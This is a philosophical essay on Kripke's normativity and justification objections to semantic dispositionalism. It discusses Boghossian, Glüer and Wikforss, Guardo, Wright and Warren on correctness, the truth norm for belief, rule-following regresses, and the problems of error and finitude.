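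Anti-normativists have to explain why people criticise one another for calling things by the wrong names. Horwich's explanation starts from a general norm in favour of believing what is true. If "dog" means dog, then "That's a dog" is true only when the speaker is pointing at a dog, so she should accept the sentence only then. The "ought" comes from the general norm, and the word's meaning only determines how that norm applies to it. Killing is similar. It is normally wrong, so the fact that a man has killed someone affects what he and others ought to do, but killing itself is just causing a death, and a definition of it need not mention right or wrong. The general norm about truth does not come from meaning either. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Horwich among those who trace the value of truth to moral or other values.

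This explanation accounts for the criticism of careless speakers without implying that the bookkeeper violated the norm, because a norm about what to believe does not forbid lying. It would fail if the general norm about truth were part of the idea of meaning or content.

### Correctness as evaluation

The American philosopher Gideon Rosen, like Peter Railton and Boghossian, rejects the assumption that a notion is normative only if it implies what people ought to do. We can judge a performance of the *Moonlight Sonata*, a dance or a way of folding a bicycle correct or incorrect. Nobody has to play the sonata, and a comedian who plays it with wrong notes may be doing exactly what she should, although her performance is still incorrect. Boghossian calls such judgements evaluative but not prescriptive, because they assess something against a standard without requiring anyone to meet it. The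 bookkeeper's "135" would then be incorrect in a normative sense even though she had no obligation to say anything else.

Rosen distinguishes being correct from the feature that makes something correct. The pianist's performance of the sonata is correct because she plays the notes in the score, which is a plain fact about sounds. To call it correct is to make the further claim that it has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct. Likewise, a true application of "green" is correct because it is true, but "correct" and "true" do not mean the same thing.

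Ginsborg reports a remark of Rosen's that helps to show what is wrong with the idea that "correct" is a placeholder. When we speak about words, we don't need "correctly", since "'green' applies to a thing if and only if it is green" is complete without it. Hattiangadi may therefore be right that "correct" is a placeholder in sentences of that kind. But when we say that a *person* used "green" correctly, we can't drop the word without losing part of what we mean, and nothing about the first kind of sentence shows that it is a placeholder in the second.

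It is less clear that the objection helps Kripke. Glüer and Wikforss reply that one can sort the uses of a word into true and false without judging any of them better, so a normativist needs an argument that semantics also requires that judgment. Ginsborg agrees with Rosen that correctness is a genuine property but doubts that this counts against dispositionalism. Once normativists concede that "she answers correctly" does not imply "she ought to answer so", they have no reason left to deny that facts about correctness can follow from facts about dispositions. A dispositionalist can say that a speaker answers correctly when she exercises the disposition that constitutes her meaning, and that her other answers result from interference.

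Boghossian holds that correctness is normative, but he too thinks that Kripke made too much of this. At most, it would show that conceptual analysis cannot define meaning in terms of dispositions. Meaning might still rest on natural facts. Any serious dispositional theory must also appeal to what a speaker would say under ideal conditions, because her ordinary dispositions include mistakes. Her ideal answers then provide a standard for her actual ones. This depends on whether anyone can describe the ideal conditions without mentioning meaning, which is again a matter of getting the extension right.

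According to Ginsborg, correctness would count against dispositionalism if we could understand what it is for a word to mean something only by understanding that some uses of it are correct. We can understand a person's dispositions without thinking of any use as correct, so an account based on them would leave out part of what meaning is. But whether something is correct seems to depend on a prior standard. Adding vermouth to gin is correct if you are making a martini and incorrect if you are making a gin fizz. Similarly, "125" seems to be correct only given that "plus" means addition, so the meaning would have to come before the correctness. Ginsborg thinks there is a more basic kind of appropriateness that needs no such standard, and her objection to dispositionalism depends on it.

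### Whether a false belief is defective

Boghossian's best example of evaluation concerns a belief. A man looks at a stopped clock and believes that it is three o'clock when it is half past four. He has every reason to trust the clock, so we cannot say that he ought to believe something else on his evidence. In Boghossian's view, something is still wrong with the belief. Calling it incorrect implies that it is defective as well as false.

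Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, had put this more strongly, saying that one ought to believe a claim only if it is true. As with Gibbard's norms, the liar is not a counterexample, because what she ought to believe about 68 + 57 does not depend on what she wants. Boghossian takes this norm to be part of what makes a state a belief, and he thinks it explains more familiar norms, such as the norm against believing things without evidence.

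Some anti-normativists, including Fred Dretske and David Papineau, reply that beliefs are true or false by nature, but that true beliefs are valuable for another reason, usually because we need them to get what we want. Others accept that there are norms on belief but deny that truth has a special place among them. If moral or practical reasons can sometimes outweigh the evidence, the standard of truth does not settle what one ought to believe, all things considered, and may be only a way of classifying beliefs.

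Glüer and Wikforss attack the norm more directly in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). Their best-known objection is that the norm cannot guide anyone. Suppose a woman wonders whether it is raining. Under the norm, she should believe that it is raining only if it is. To apply the norm, she first has to find out whether it is raining, and once she has made up her mind, she already has the belief that the norm was supposed to help her form. Whichever conclusion she has reached will also seem to her to satisfy the norm, because she will take it to be true.

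Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen objected that this confuses the condition under which the norm recommends a belief, which is that it is raining, with the state of mind someone needs to apply the norm. Glüer and Wikforss restated the argument in *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010) to show that it contains no such confusion. Steglich-Petersen replied in *The No Guidance Argument* (2013) that the new version takes too narrow a view of how a norm can influence behaviour. Boghossian's comparison with the investor's rule "buy low and sell high" supports him. An investor may be unable to tell whether today's price is low, so the rule is useless as an instruction, but it explains why she should follow rules she can apply, such as "study the company's accounts". The norm of truth could likewise explain why the woman should look out of the window. Glüer and Wikforss have therefore shown that the norm gives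 no direct guidance, which does not refute it. They may still ask whether the rules of evidence would need the norm if people simply wanted true beliefs.

Their paper also considers the more ambitious view that norms give thoughts their content. If a thinker follows a rule by intending to follow it, the intention needs a content, which would require another rule, and so on without end. If she follows it without any such state, it is hard to see what "following a rule" adds to "regularly thinking in this way". Some normativists answer that a rule can be in force without guiding anyone, as a law binds citizens who have never accepted it. That stops the regress, but laws are put in force by legislatures and courts, and the normativist has to find something that puts rules of thought in force.

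Even if belief is subject to a norm, Kripke's argument needs a norm on content. Gibbard noticed that an argument for such a norm can easily prove too much. It is correct to believe that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest if and only if he did. If "correct" implies "ought", and the two halves of that sentence are conceptually equivalent, then the fact that Mallory reached the summit is itself normative, and so is every other fact. Boghossian answers that a fact is normative only if nobody could understand it without understanding that an "ought" follows from it; it is not enough that the "ought" follows. One can understand what it is to reach a summit without having the idea of "ought", but he thinks that nobody understands what it is to *believe* that Mallory reached the summit without understanding that one ought to believe it only if he did.

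Content has to pass the same test, which is difficult because the norm on belief does not apply to attitudes such as hope and desire. In 2003 Boghossian thought that content might still be normative if we can understand it only through its role in belief. He argued that the idea of desire depends on the idea of belief, because someone who wants things to be a certain way either believes they are not that way or is unsure whether they are. On his view, we can imagine a creature that has beliefs and no desires, but not the reverse. He was less sure about merely entertaining a thought, and he left that question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that children acquire the idea of desire before that of belief. It adds that Boghossian's account implies that his opponents lack the concept of content altogether, which is hard to believe because they write about content extensively.

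By 2022 Boghossian had come to attribute the norm to belief. Since then, some normativists have stopped deriving semantic norms from truth and started instead from sentences that cannot both be true, such as "The train left at noon" and "The train left at one". They argue that, because of what these sentences mean, one ought not to commit oneself to both, even if both are false. But a liar can assert one to her husband and the other to the police without being committed to either. The prohibition applies to her commitments, much as Boghossian's norm applies to beliefs, and meaning only determines which commitments conflict. A dispositionalist could then explain what "plus" stands for and leave what is wrong with believing that 68 + 57 is 5 to a theory of belief.

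## The demand stated as a justification: why the answer is not a leap in the dark

Liars are a problem for the claim that speakers ought to say what is true, but they still have reasons for what they say. The bookkeeper who lies to the burglar by answering "135" is not guessing, because she knows what "plus" means. In the justification formulation, Kripke asks how meaning something by "plus" can give her a reason for her answer, and whether a disposition could also give her one.

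Kripke begins on page 10 of his book, where he writes that when he computes 68 + 57, he ordinarily supposes that he is not making "an unjustified leap in the dark". He takes himself to be following directions he gave himself earlier, which settle what to say in the new case. The dispositionalist tells him only that "125" is the answer he would have given in the past. On page 23, Kripke grants this and asks how it shows that "125" was a justified answer and not "a mere jack-in-the-box unjustified and arbitrary response". A jack-in-the-box also has a disposition, since it springs up whenever someone opens the lid, but its response isn't justified.

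### Which objection Kripke had in mind

Most commentators take the normativity objection to be about obligation. In *Kripke's Normativity Argument*, Zalabardo (1997) found a different principle in it, which he noted that Brian Loar, Warren Goldfarb and Ruth Millikan had seen before him. On his reading, a meaning fact has to justify speakers' judgments about where their words apply. It can do so only if their way of deciding involves "conscious engagement with the facts that determine how these questions should be answered" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The way of deciding can be simple, and for "red" it may be just looking at the thing.

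In *Semantic Dispositionalism and Non-Inferential Knowledge*, Guardo (2014) bases his argument on a remark of Kripke's that has no role in the obligation reading. After the jack-in-the-box passage, Kripke asks whether he is supposed to justify his answer by a hypothesis about his past dispositions: "Do I record and investigate the past physiology of my brain?" How speakers find out about their dispositions would be irrelevant if Kripke's point were that no "ought" follows from a disposition, but it matters if a speaker's reason has to be something she is already aware of when she answers.

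Kripke also links this passage to his slogan on page 37 that the relation of meaning to future action is normative. Right after stating the slogan, he says that he has returned to his original intuition, and that the dispositional account ignores the fact that the answer to "Which function did I mean?" is "justificatory of my present response". So he explains the slogan in terms of justification.

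Other passages seem to favour the obligation reading. On page 24, Kripke says that whatever he is disposed to do, "there is a unique thing that I should do". Guardo points out that Kripke has just considered an appeal to the speaker's present dispositions, which would make every answer right by definition. Guardo thinks the sentence rejects only that appeal, which is plausible. On page 37, Kripke contrasts what a speaker *will* answer with what she *should* answer, and Guardo's reading of this contrast is harder to accept. He suggests that Kripke calls the dispositional account "descriptive" because speakers do not know their dispositions directly, but the difference between "will" and "should" has nothing to do with how speakers know things. Kripke probably had both demands in mind.

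Martin Kusch's *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, gives the most detailed version of the justification demand. Kusch thinks that the mental state of meaning addition must guide and instruct the speaker, and that she must be able to refer to it to justify her use of "plus". He does not think this demand involves any obligation that holds whatever the speaker wants. The state must also justify the way she usually produces her answer, since competent speakers do not normally stop to wonder what "plus" means before they add. If her only justification were a theory about her own past behaviour, she would have to consult it before she could answer with confidence.

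### Guardo's argument step by step

Guardo turns Kripke's remarks into an explicit argument against dispositionalism. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. It is part of the concept of meaning that what a speaker means by a word can justify her use of it, which is usually unhesitating.
2. What she means can justify her use only if she knows what she means without inferring it from anything else.
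3. So speakers know without inference what they mean by their words.
4. To answer Kripke, dispositionalism must be an analysis of the concept of meaning, and not merely a discovery about what meaning turns out to be.
5. So dispositionalism can succeed only if speakers know the relevant dispositions without inference.
6. These dispositions must include some that the speaker has never exercised.
7. Speakers do not know their unexercised dispositions without inference.
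8. So no dispositional analysis of meaning succeeds.

An example from Guardo's later paper, *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, illustrates the opening steps. Guardo imagines remarking that analytic philosophers greatly respect Schelling's work. His listener is surprised, because she thinks he is talking about the German idealist F. W. J. Schelling. He justifies his remark by explaining that he meant the American economist Thomas Schelling. He just knows whom he meant, without having to form a hypothesis about himself or check which Schelling he has tended to talk about.

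This kind of justification can depend on the speaker's aims. The fact that he meant the economist may justify his remark only if he wanted to say something true, and Guardo accepts this. Guardo's argument therefore does not require any of the obligations that the example of the liar seems to disprove.

In support of the seventh step, Guardo considers how a speaker might learn about her dispositions. She can observe what she says, but she learns from this only about dispositions she has exercised. She can infer from the stability of her dispositions that she will answer tomorrow as she did today, but then her knowledge is not direct. If she kept a continuous record of the state of her brain, she might know her unexercised dispositions directly, but nobody does this. Guardo concludes that people as they actually are know what they mean but do not know their dispositions in the same way. He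 does not claim that knowing them in that way is impossible.

A speaker can easily find out what she would say to "68 plus 57?" by asking herself the question and seeing what she answers. This doesn't help the dispositionalist, because the speaker learns about her disposition by using "plus" to work out a sum, so her knowledge of the disposition comes after the use it was supposed to justify.

The fourth step is more doubtful. If scientists discovered that pain is a state of the nervous system, someone in pain would still know without inference that she was in pain, even if she knew nothing about her nerves. Similarly, if meaning addition turned out to be a complicated disposition, a speaker could know directly that she means addition without knowing that her state is a disposition. Guardo rules this out by requiring an analysis of the concept of meaning, because he thinks Kripke's puzzle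 shows how poorly we understand it. But the sceptic asked which fact makes it true that she means addition, and a discovery of this sort would answer that question. Guardo's argument therefore defeats, at most, attempts to define meaning in terms of dispositions, which is the same limit Boghossian found in the argument from correctness.

A dispositionalist who gives this reply still has to explain how speakers know what they mean. People presumably know they are in pain partly because it hurts. But Crispin Wright, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, says that states like meaning something have "no distinctive occurrent phenomenology", so there is nothing it is like to be in them at a given moment. They must also fit what the speaker goes on to do, much as dispositions must. Yet speakers report these states with authority and without effort. Wright had already used this point against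 dispositional accounts in 1989, as a separate complaint from Kripke's. Guardo thinks it is the core of Kripke's objection and can be stated without the word "justify", by starting from the claim that speakers know without inference what they mean. The argument is then simpler and does not depend on a theory of justification, but it is no longer an objection about normativity.

### Meanings in the mind and the reference of words

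How much this objection covers depends on what a dispositional theory is meant to explain. In the paper with the Schelling example, Guardo separates two questions that Kripke runs together. The first is what it is for a speaker to mean addition by "+", which is a question about a mental state. The second is what makes the sign "+" refer to addition, which is a question about a word. He finds a trace of the second question in Kripke's care to choose a function that fits all the speaker's past answers. This care would be unnecessary if Kripke were interested only in the mind, since past answers are not a candidate for a mental state. They are, however, a natural candidate for part of what gives a public sign its reference.

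Guardo thinks the objection is very strong against a dispositional theory of the mental state, because speakers have direct access to what they mean but not to their dispositions. He finds no similar contrast for reference. He is certain that "+" refers to addition, but he is equally confident that his dispositions and those of other speakers follow addition and not a function like quaddition. The way he knows the first fact gives him no reason to think it is different from the second. He thinks this may explain why philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor found dispositional theories attractive when Kripke thought them obviously inadequate. Dretske and Fodor may have been thinking mainly about reference.

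The distinction is useful, but it protects dispositionalism about words from the objection only if a word's reference does not depend on what speakers mean by it. If "+" refers to addition *because* people mean addition by it, a complete theory of its reference must include an account of what they mean, and the objection applies again.

Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, limits the objection in another way. Many philosophers believe that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain, called a language of thought. An ordinary person has no access to these symbols and may never have heard of them, so it is implausible that whatever gives them their content must also be her reason for using them one way rather than another. Boghossian thinks that Kripke's complaint about the jack-in-the-box looks true of what people do for reasons, such as following a rule, but false of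 these symbols. He thinks there is a strong case that using a public word is like following a rule in this respect. The objection then applies to a dispositional account of a speaker's understanding of "plus", but not automatically to a dispositional account of the content of her thoughts.

### Being normative and being able to justify

Even where the demand for justification applies, it is different from the demand that normativists and anti-normativists argue about. Boghossian's 2022 paper explains the difference by comparing meaning with perception. A woman who sees that it is raining has a justification for believing that it is. Perception can justify beliefs, and if it has this role, it has it necessarily. But one can understand what it is for something to look a certain way to someone without any idea of what anyone ought to do. So perception can justify beliefs without itself being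 normative.

The comparison also weakens Gampel's argument that no natural fact could have an essential capacity to justify. Perception seems to have such a capacity, and it is not obvious that perception lies outside nature. A defender of Gampel would have to deny one of these claims or explain what meaning has that perception lacks.

The *Justificatory Thesis*, as Boghossian calls it, is the claim that a speaker's grasp of a word's meaning must be able to justify her use of it. Suppose a man sees a leaf in good light and says "Here is a green thing". His eyesight justifies his belief that the leaf is green, but it does not explain why "green" is a sensible word for expressing that belief. His reason for saying "green" rather than "red" or "quickly" comes from what he means by "green". Similarly, arithmetic justifies the belief that 68 and 57 make 125, and what a speaker means by "plus"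 justifies her in answering "125" when asked "What is 68 plus 57?"

It isn't clear how a disposition could justify the speaker's answer, since being disposed to do something does not make one justified in doing it. A dispositionalist may argue that the speaker is justified in saying "125" because she would say it under ideal conditions, where nothing interferes with her. Boghossian replies that speakers do not normally know what those conditions are and could not work out what they would say in them. The justification has to be what philosophers call *internalist*, meaning that the speaker is aware of it and can see its relevance to what she is doing.

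In the earlier paper, Boghossian thinks Kripke should have written "rationalize" where he wrote "justify", because people also follow bad rules. A gambler who believes black is due after a long run of reds bets heavily on black. His bet is not justified, but it makes sense given the rule he follows. With this change, Boghossian argues directly that accepting a rule cannot be the same as having a disposition to conform to it. His example is *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one conclude q from p and "if p, then q". If a woman accepts the rule, this explains and rationalizes her drawing the conclusion. It also explains and rationalizes her being *disposed* to draw it, even if something distracts her first. But nothing explains or rationalizes itself, so her accepting the rule is not her being disposed to follow it.

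This argument is weak as an argument about explanation. A dispositionalist can say that her general disposition to reason by *modus ponens* explains why she is disposed to draw this particular conclusion now, just as the general fragility of a glass explains why it would break if it fell off this table. The two dispositions are different, so neither is explaining itself. The argument is stronger as a point about rationalizing. Someone who asks why she drew the conclusion wants to know what she saw in favour of it, and she does not tell him that by saying "I generally draw conclusions like that".

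### Whether reliability would be enough

The objection would be much weaker if a speaker could have a justification without being aware of it. *Externalists* about knowledge and justification hold that she can, and Zalabardo cites the work of Alvin Goldman and D. M. Armstrong as examples. Such accounts may count a belief as justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. A child can know that there is a dog in front of her because her eyes work well, even if she has no beliefs about her eyes. A dispositionalist could say that "125" is no leap in the dark because it comes from a disposition that reliably produces the right answer.

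Suppose a man has never learned to add, but since a blow to the head, the correct sum comes into his mind whenever he hears a question such as "68 plus 57?" The first time this happens, he says "125" without any idea why. An internalist will call his answer a leap in the dark that happens to be correct. An externalist may say that he is justified from the start, because his method is as good as anyone's. After a thousand correct answers, his record also gives him a reason that an internalist can accept, but he is then relying on a hypothesis about himself of the kind Kripke thought ordinary speakers did not need.

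The example suggests that Kripke was asking for more than reliability, and it shows that the argument appeals to reliability too early. The man is reliable at giving sums, but if he meant quaddition by "plus", he would be reliably wrong about 68 plus 57. So we have to know what he means before we can say whether his disposition leads to right answers. In the simple form of dispositionalism, he could not be unreliable, because whatever he was disposed to say would be right by definition. A theory that uses ideal conditions does better, since his everyday answers could match his ideal ones more or less often. But such a theory must first solve the problems of error and finitude. If it did, and externalism were true, it could easily meet the demand for justification.

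The justification formulation is a separate objection to dispositionalism only if speakers have to be aware of what justifies them, or if, as Guardo proposes, we instead say that they know directly what they mean. Externalism about perceptual beliefs does not settle whether speakers need to be aware of their justification. The child's eyes let her see a dog whether or not she understands how they work, whereas the man in Boghossian's example is choosing a word, and people can usually give reasons for their choices. Speakers can correct misunderstandings as easily as Guardo does with "Schelling", which is good evidence that they are aware of what they mean. But the internalist form of the objection requires that this awareness guide them each time they apply a word, and the evidence for that is weaker.

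### Whether any theory can meet the demand

If no theory of meaning can satisfy the demand, failing to satisfy it is not a special defect of dispositionalism. *Kripke's Account of the Rule-Following Considerations* (Guardo 2012) gives a general reason to suspect that none can. Take the word "carmine", which stands for a deep red. Standard examples seem not to settle how to use it. We count a thing as carmine if its colour is close enough to theirs, but somebody could treat the examples as showing what "carmine" does *not* apply to. He would be odd, but what makes him wrong? An explanation of how to use the examples would be open to reinterpretation, like the instruction to count marbles. The same goes for a mental glimpse of the property of being carmine, and for the agreement of other speakers. Guardo concludes that Kripke's sceptic and most of his opponents both assume that something must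 lie beneath our practice and justify it. The opponents set this requirement, and the sceptic only points out that nothing can meet it.

Guardo extends this argument to dispositions, but it seems to work best against things a speaker consults. Examples, explanations and images all leave open how she should take them. But she calls things "carmine" without first consulting her disposition to do so and deciding what to do about it. This is a problem for an internalist, because things a speaker does not consult look unfit to be her reasons, and she still has to apply the things she does consult.

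Boghossian finds a difficulty that remains even if the sceptic loses the argument about plus and quus. Suppose a man has adopted the rule that he will answer every email as soon as he receives it, and suppose that the content of the rule is completely definite. An email arrives. To act on his rule, he has to notice that this is an email he has just received and conclude that he should answer it now. Drawing a conclusion is an inference, and inference is itself a case of following a rule, roughly "From 'If C, do A' and C, conclude 'Do A'". To follow *that* rule, he has to notice that it applies here and draw a further conclusion, and so on without end. The trouble comes from five claims that cannot all be true:

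1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to be in a mental state that has the rule as its content.
4. Acting on such a state requires an inference to what the rule calls for in the circumstances.
5. Inference involves following a rule.

This resembles a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but demands a further premise before accepting the conclusion. People usually take Carroll's puzzle to be about how we can justify rules of inference, but Boghossian is asking how anyone can follow such a rule at all, even a bad one. He thinks Wittgenstein had the same worry. In section 219 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that a rule could trace out all its applications in advance, and asks, "if something of this sort really were the case, how would it help?"

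In *Replies Part I*, Wright (2012) calls this the *Inference problem* and adds a second, the *Minor Premise problem*. A chess player who wonders whether she may castle needs to know the rule, but she also needs a *minor premise*: the judgment that, among other things, she has not yet moved her king or the rook and the squares between them are empty. Her conclusion is rational only if this judgment is rational too. If every rational judgment comes from applying a rule, she must have reached the minor premise by applying another rule, which needed its own minor premise. She could then make no rational judgment without having already made another. This problem would remain even if inference did not involve following rules.

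The problem is clearest with simple words. Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, tries to write down a rule for "red" on the model of the rule for castling. It would begin "If a thing is …, it is correct to call it 'red'", and only "red" fits the gap. A speaker could follow this rule only if she could already recognise things as red before she understood the word. Some philosophers would accept this, because they think people first have concepts and then learn words for them. Wright, following Wittgenstein, thinks that for a large class of concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word. If so, a competent speaker who looks at a tomato and says "red" has not derived her answer from a rule and a premise, and in that sense she has no reason for it.

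One natural response is to say that the reasoning is unconscious. Christopher Peacocke suggests that thinkers have tacit knowledge of rules for their concepts. The rule for *round* is that a thing is round if it has the shape that things appear to have when we experience them as round. The brain uses this rule to get from an experience to a judgment. Wright grants that this would solve the Minor Premise problem, because the process starts from an experience, and nobody needs a reason for having an experience. But the Inference problem comes back. If a step in the brain counts as rational only when a stored rule calls for it, the brain must first derive the instruction to take that step from the general rule, which is another step. Wright concludes that in any rational thinker some steps merely conform to a rule and do not result from representing it, which he calls "brute rationality".

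### What can give way

Boghossian and Wright disagree about which assumption to drop. Boghossian first considers dropping his third claim, that accepting a rule is a mental state with the rule as its content. If accepting a rule were a disposition instead, no inference would be necessary, just as a glass can break without inferring that it should. But he thinks that dispositional accounts fail because of finitude and error, and because dispositions do not rationalize what people do. He ends by tentatively suggesting that one might drop the fourth claim and accept as a basic fact that a general rule can be someone's reason for acting without any inference.

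Wright finds this too hard to believe. If someone follows a general rule through a series of cases, she must somehow apply it to each one, and he does not see how she could do so without something like inference. He would rather deny that inference always involves following a rule. He admits that it is then unclear what makes an inference rational, and that the Minor Premise problem still needs an answer.

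Miller (2024), in *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning*, sides with the option Wright rejects. In section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Miller connects this with Wittgenstein's remark in section 219 that he follows the rule "blindly", and uses it to block both Boghossian's argument and Wright's. A person who understands a rule can simply apply it, with no intermediate step to start a regress. Miller builds a non-reductionist theory of understanding on this idea.

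His reply is the most direct way to stop the regress, but it has to address more than interpretation. An interpretation gives the meaning of a rule, and Boghossian supposes from the start that the man knows exactly what his email rule means. That leaves unexplained how a general instruction leads to a particular act. Someone who applies a rule without interpreting it may still be making an inference. The best support for the claim that no inference is involved comes from Wright's own discussion of "red", where the speaker seems to have nothing from which to infer her answer. If basic uses of words are like this, inference cannot be what connects understanding with use in general, even if it does so in chess.

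Some philosophers would still like the speaker to have a reason for saying "red", and an obvious candidate is how the tomato looks. Wright argues that its look can be her reason without the help of a rule only if her experience already presents the tomato *as red*, which is John McDowell's view of perception. Wright doubts that this helps, because one then has to explain how the concept *red* got into the experience. Boghossian suggests that a speaker's grasp of "green" gives her an intuition that the word applies to what she sees, though he calls this the merest hint of an answer. Kripke's sceptic would ask why an intuition in favour of "green" should count for more than a strong inclination to say it.

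None of this makes basic uses of words careless or wrong. As Wright quotes Wittgenstein, "to use the word without a justification does not mean to use it wrongfully". The speaker who says "red" can be right or wrong, will normally accept correction, and can use her judgment as a reason for others. An ability also doesn't have to rest on a particular kind of inner process to count as rational. Wright compares the demand for such a process to the idea that a tennis player's good choice of shots is a real skill only if the right kind of thinking lies behind it.

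A dispositionalist can make use of all this. A speaker who is asked why she said "125" can explain that 8 and 7 make 15, that she wrote down the 5 and carried the 1, and that 6, 5 and 1 make 12. The dispositionalist can accept that these are her reasons. If someone keeps asking, she will reach steps for which she has no further reason, such as taking "8" to stand for eight, and he can say that in taking these steps she is exercising a disposition. Kripke would object that a disposition does not justify such a step, but if Wright is right about basic cases, neither does any rule she has in mind. The regress does not help the dispositionalist with Guardo's simpler point, however. The speaker knows that she means addition without having studied her own behaviour, and he still has to explain how she could know this if meaning addition is a matter of what she would say in cases she has never considered.

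## Dispositional and causal theories

A dispositionalist needs a theory on which a speaker means addition before he can explain how she knows that she means it. The simple version that Kripke criticizes fails to provide one, because a speaker's dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. Dispositionalists have been trying to repair it ever since.

Philosophers have good reasons to try to explain meaning through dispositions. Dispositions cover cases that past use leaves open, and Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, notes that this approach suits the many philosophers who lean towards naturalism. It is also hard to believe that meaning could vary independently of dispositions. If two people would give the same answers to every question, accept the same corrections and draw the same conclusions, few of us would think that one means addition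 and the other quaddition.

Causal theories share these attractions. On such a theory, "horse" means horse because horses cause people to use the word. But most horses have never caused anyone to use it, so the theory has to include what horses would cause people to say. For this reason, Boghossian argued in 1989 that a causal theory is a kind of dispositional theory. On a dispositional theory, a speaker means horse by "horse" if she is disposed to apply the word to horses. He also classed theories that identify a word's meaning with its role in a speaker's reasoning as dispositional. So if dispositional theories fail, most naturalistic theories of meaning fail too.

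### The man who forgets to carry

To work out 19 + 19, Kripke's man who always forgets to carry adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds the tens digits 1 and 1 to get 2, and answers "28". Asked for 68 + 57, he would say "115". His answers fit a definite function that adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit of each total, except in the leftmost column, where it keeps the whole total.

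Simple dispositionalism implies that this is the function he means by "plus", so "28" is correct and he has never tried to add. The same problem arises for the word "horse". A woman who calls horses "horse" may also be disposed to say "horse" when she sees a horsey-looking cow on a dark night. The simple theory implies that she is right about the cow, and that her word means something like *horse or horsey-looking cow on a dark night*.

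To treat "28" as a mistake, a theory has to count some dispositions and ignore others. According to Boghossian, the theorist must find a property shared by all and only the dispositions to use the word correctly, and describe it without mentioning meaning or content. Describing it as "being a disposition to add" would be circular.

The man must also have some disposition that favours "38", and it isn't obvious that he does. He has one if, after counting two heaps of 19 marbles and getting 38, he would look back at his sum and cross out the "28". But another man might trust his sum and conclude that he had miscounted the marbles, however often he counted them. It is much less clear that this second man means addition.

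A theorist might look to the community for a disposition that favours "38", and say that a speaker uses a word correctly when he agrees with what its members are disposed to say. This gives the right result for the man, since everyone else says "38". But Boghossian points out that a cow that can fool one person on a dark night can fool 17,000 people just like him. If they all called it a horse, the community would be right by definition, and "horse" would again apply to some cows. If the theorist replies that only some of the community's dispositions count, he needs a way to select them, and he might as well use it on the individual's dispositions.

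### Sums that nobody could finish

The problem of finitude remains even if a woman always carries correctly when she adds, because some numbers are too long for her to take in. Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions are infinite in a sense. A fragile glass could break in infinitely many places and at infinitely many times. It would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, yet we can say that it would break if someone struck it there. Likewise, Blackburn thinks, the woman has an *extended disposition* that covers the numbers she can't take in. The answer she would accept is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses.

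The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule. The answers a speaker can give fit the procedure for addition, but they also fit a procedure that differs from it only for numbers too large for her to add. Blackburn must therefore say what the speaker would answer without assuming which procedure she is using.

In 1989, before his view changed, Boghossian thought Kripke had dismissed idealisation too quickly. Kripke had asked how anyone could know what would happen if extra matter filled his brain. But, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor had pointed out, physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. Boghossian accepted that some idealisations are illegitimate. For example, a tortoise cannot outrun a hare merely because it would if it were bigger and faster. But he thought Kripke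 still had to show that idealising a person's ability to add is illegitimate in the same way.

By 2015, Boghossian himself was arguing that a woman's dispositions do not include the answers she would give to sums if she had a vastly larger brain. A fragile glass keeps its physical structure on Alpha Centauri, so its breaking there would manifest the fragility it has here. But to deal with the longest sums, the woman might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody would say she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

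One could instead imagine her with a very long life and endless paper, but the same brain. Guardo grants that this would preserve the link with her actual abilities, but it doesn't deal with incorrigible mistakes. The man who forgets to carry would keep forgetting, however much time and paper he had. We could correct this by changing his brain, but then his answers would no longer reflect his actual dispositions.

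Jared Warren, in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), tries to solve the problem without giving anyone a better brain. As Guardo explains his theory, it distinguishes three ways of being disposed to give an answer:

- A speaker has a *simple* disposition if she would give the answer directly, as most adults would for 2 + 2.
- She has a *complex* disposition if she would reach it through intermediate steps, as with 1,091 + 2,906.
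- She has a *composite* disposition if she has a disposition for each step, and the steps together would produce the answer, even if she could never complete them all.

Suppose a very slow adder tries to work out 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825 and dies at the fourteenth step. She has no complex disposition to give the answer. But she can add 9 and 5, write down the 4 and carry the 1, and she can do the same for every other column. She therefore has what Warren calls a composite disposition to answer 945,366,953,405,264.

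Guardo objects that a composite disposition is not really a disposition, because having the parts of a complex disposition is like buying the bricks for a house rather than the house itself. One could add that the same parts can be combined in more than one way. The steps of an addition produce the sum only if the speaker links them in the usual way, and a sceptic can imagine a way of linking them that leads to 5 after the billionth column.

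Warren has a good reply to the worry about linking. At any time, we could hand the woman a sum that other people had half finished. If she would respond only to the digits in front of her and the number carried, however many columns came before, then her present dispositions favour the ordinary way of going on, and she needs no larger brain. But this shows only what the steps would produce if every step went right. She may also have a complex disposition to get a sixty-digit sum wrong because she tires, and Guardo asks why her composite disposition should outweigh it. Warren accepts that his solution to finitude depends on solving the problem of error.

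### Warren's three conditions

Warren does not count all of a speaker's dispositions. To determine what she means, an answer has to meet three conditions:

- *Normality:* she gives it in situations where nothing inside or outside her, such as drink, exhaustion or a mind-altering gas, interferes with her thinking.
- *Generality:* she gives it in the overwhelming majority of these situations.
- *Stability:* as she makes more and more independent attempts at the problem, the proportion of other answers approaches zero.

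She means addition by "plus" if the answers that meet these conditions are the sums. Stability seems to require that she check her work and catch her mistakes, because if she kept making one mistake in every fifty attempts, the proportion of mistakes would never fall to zero.

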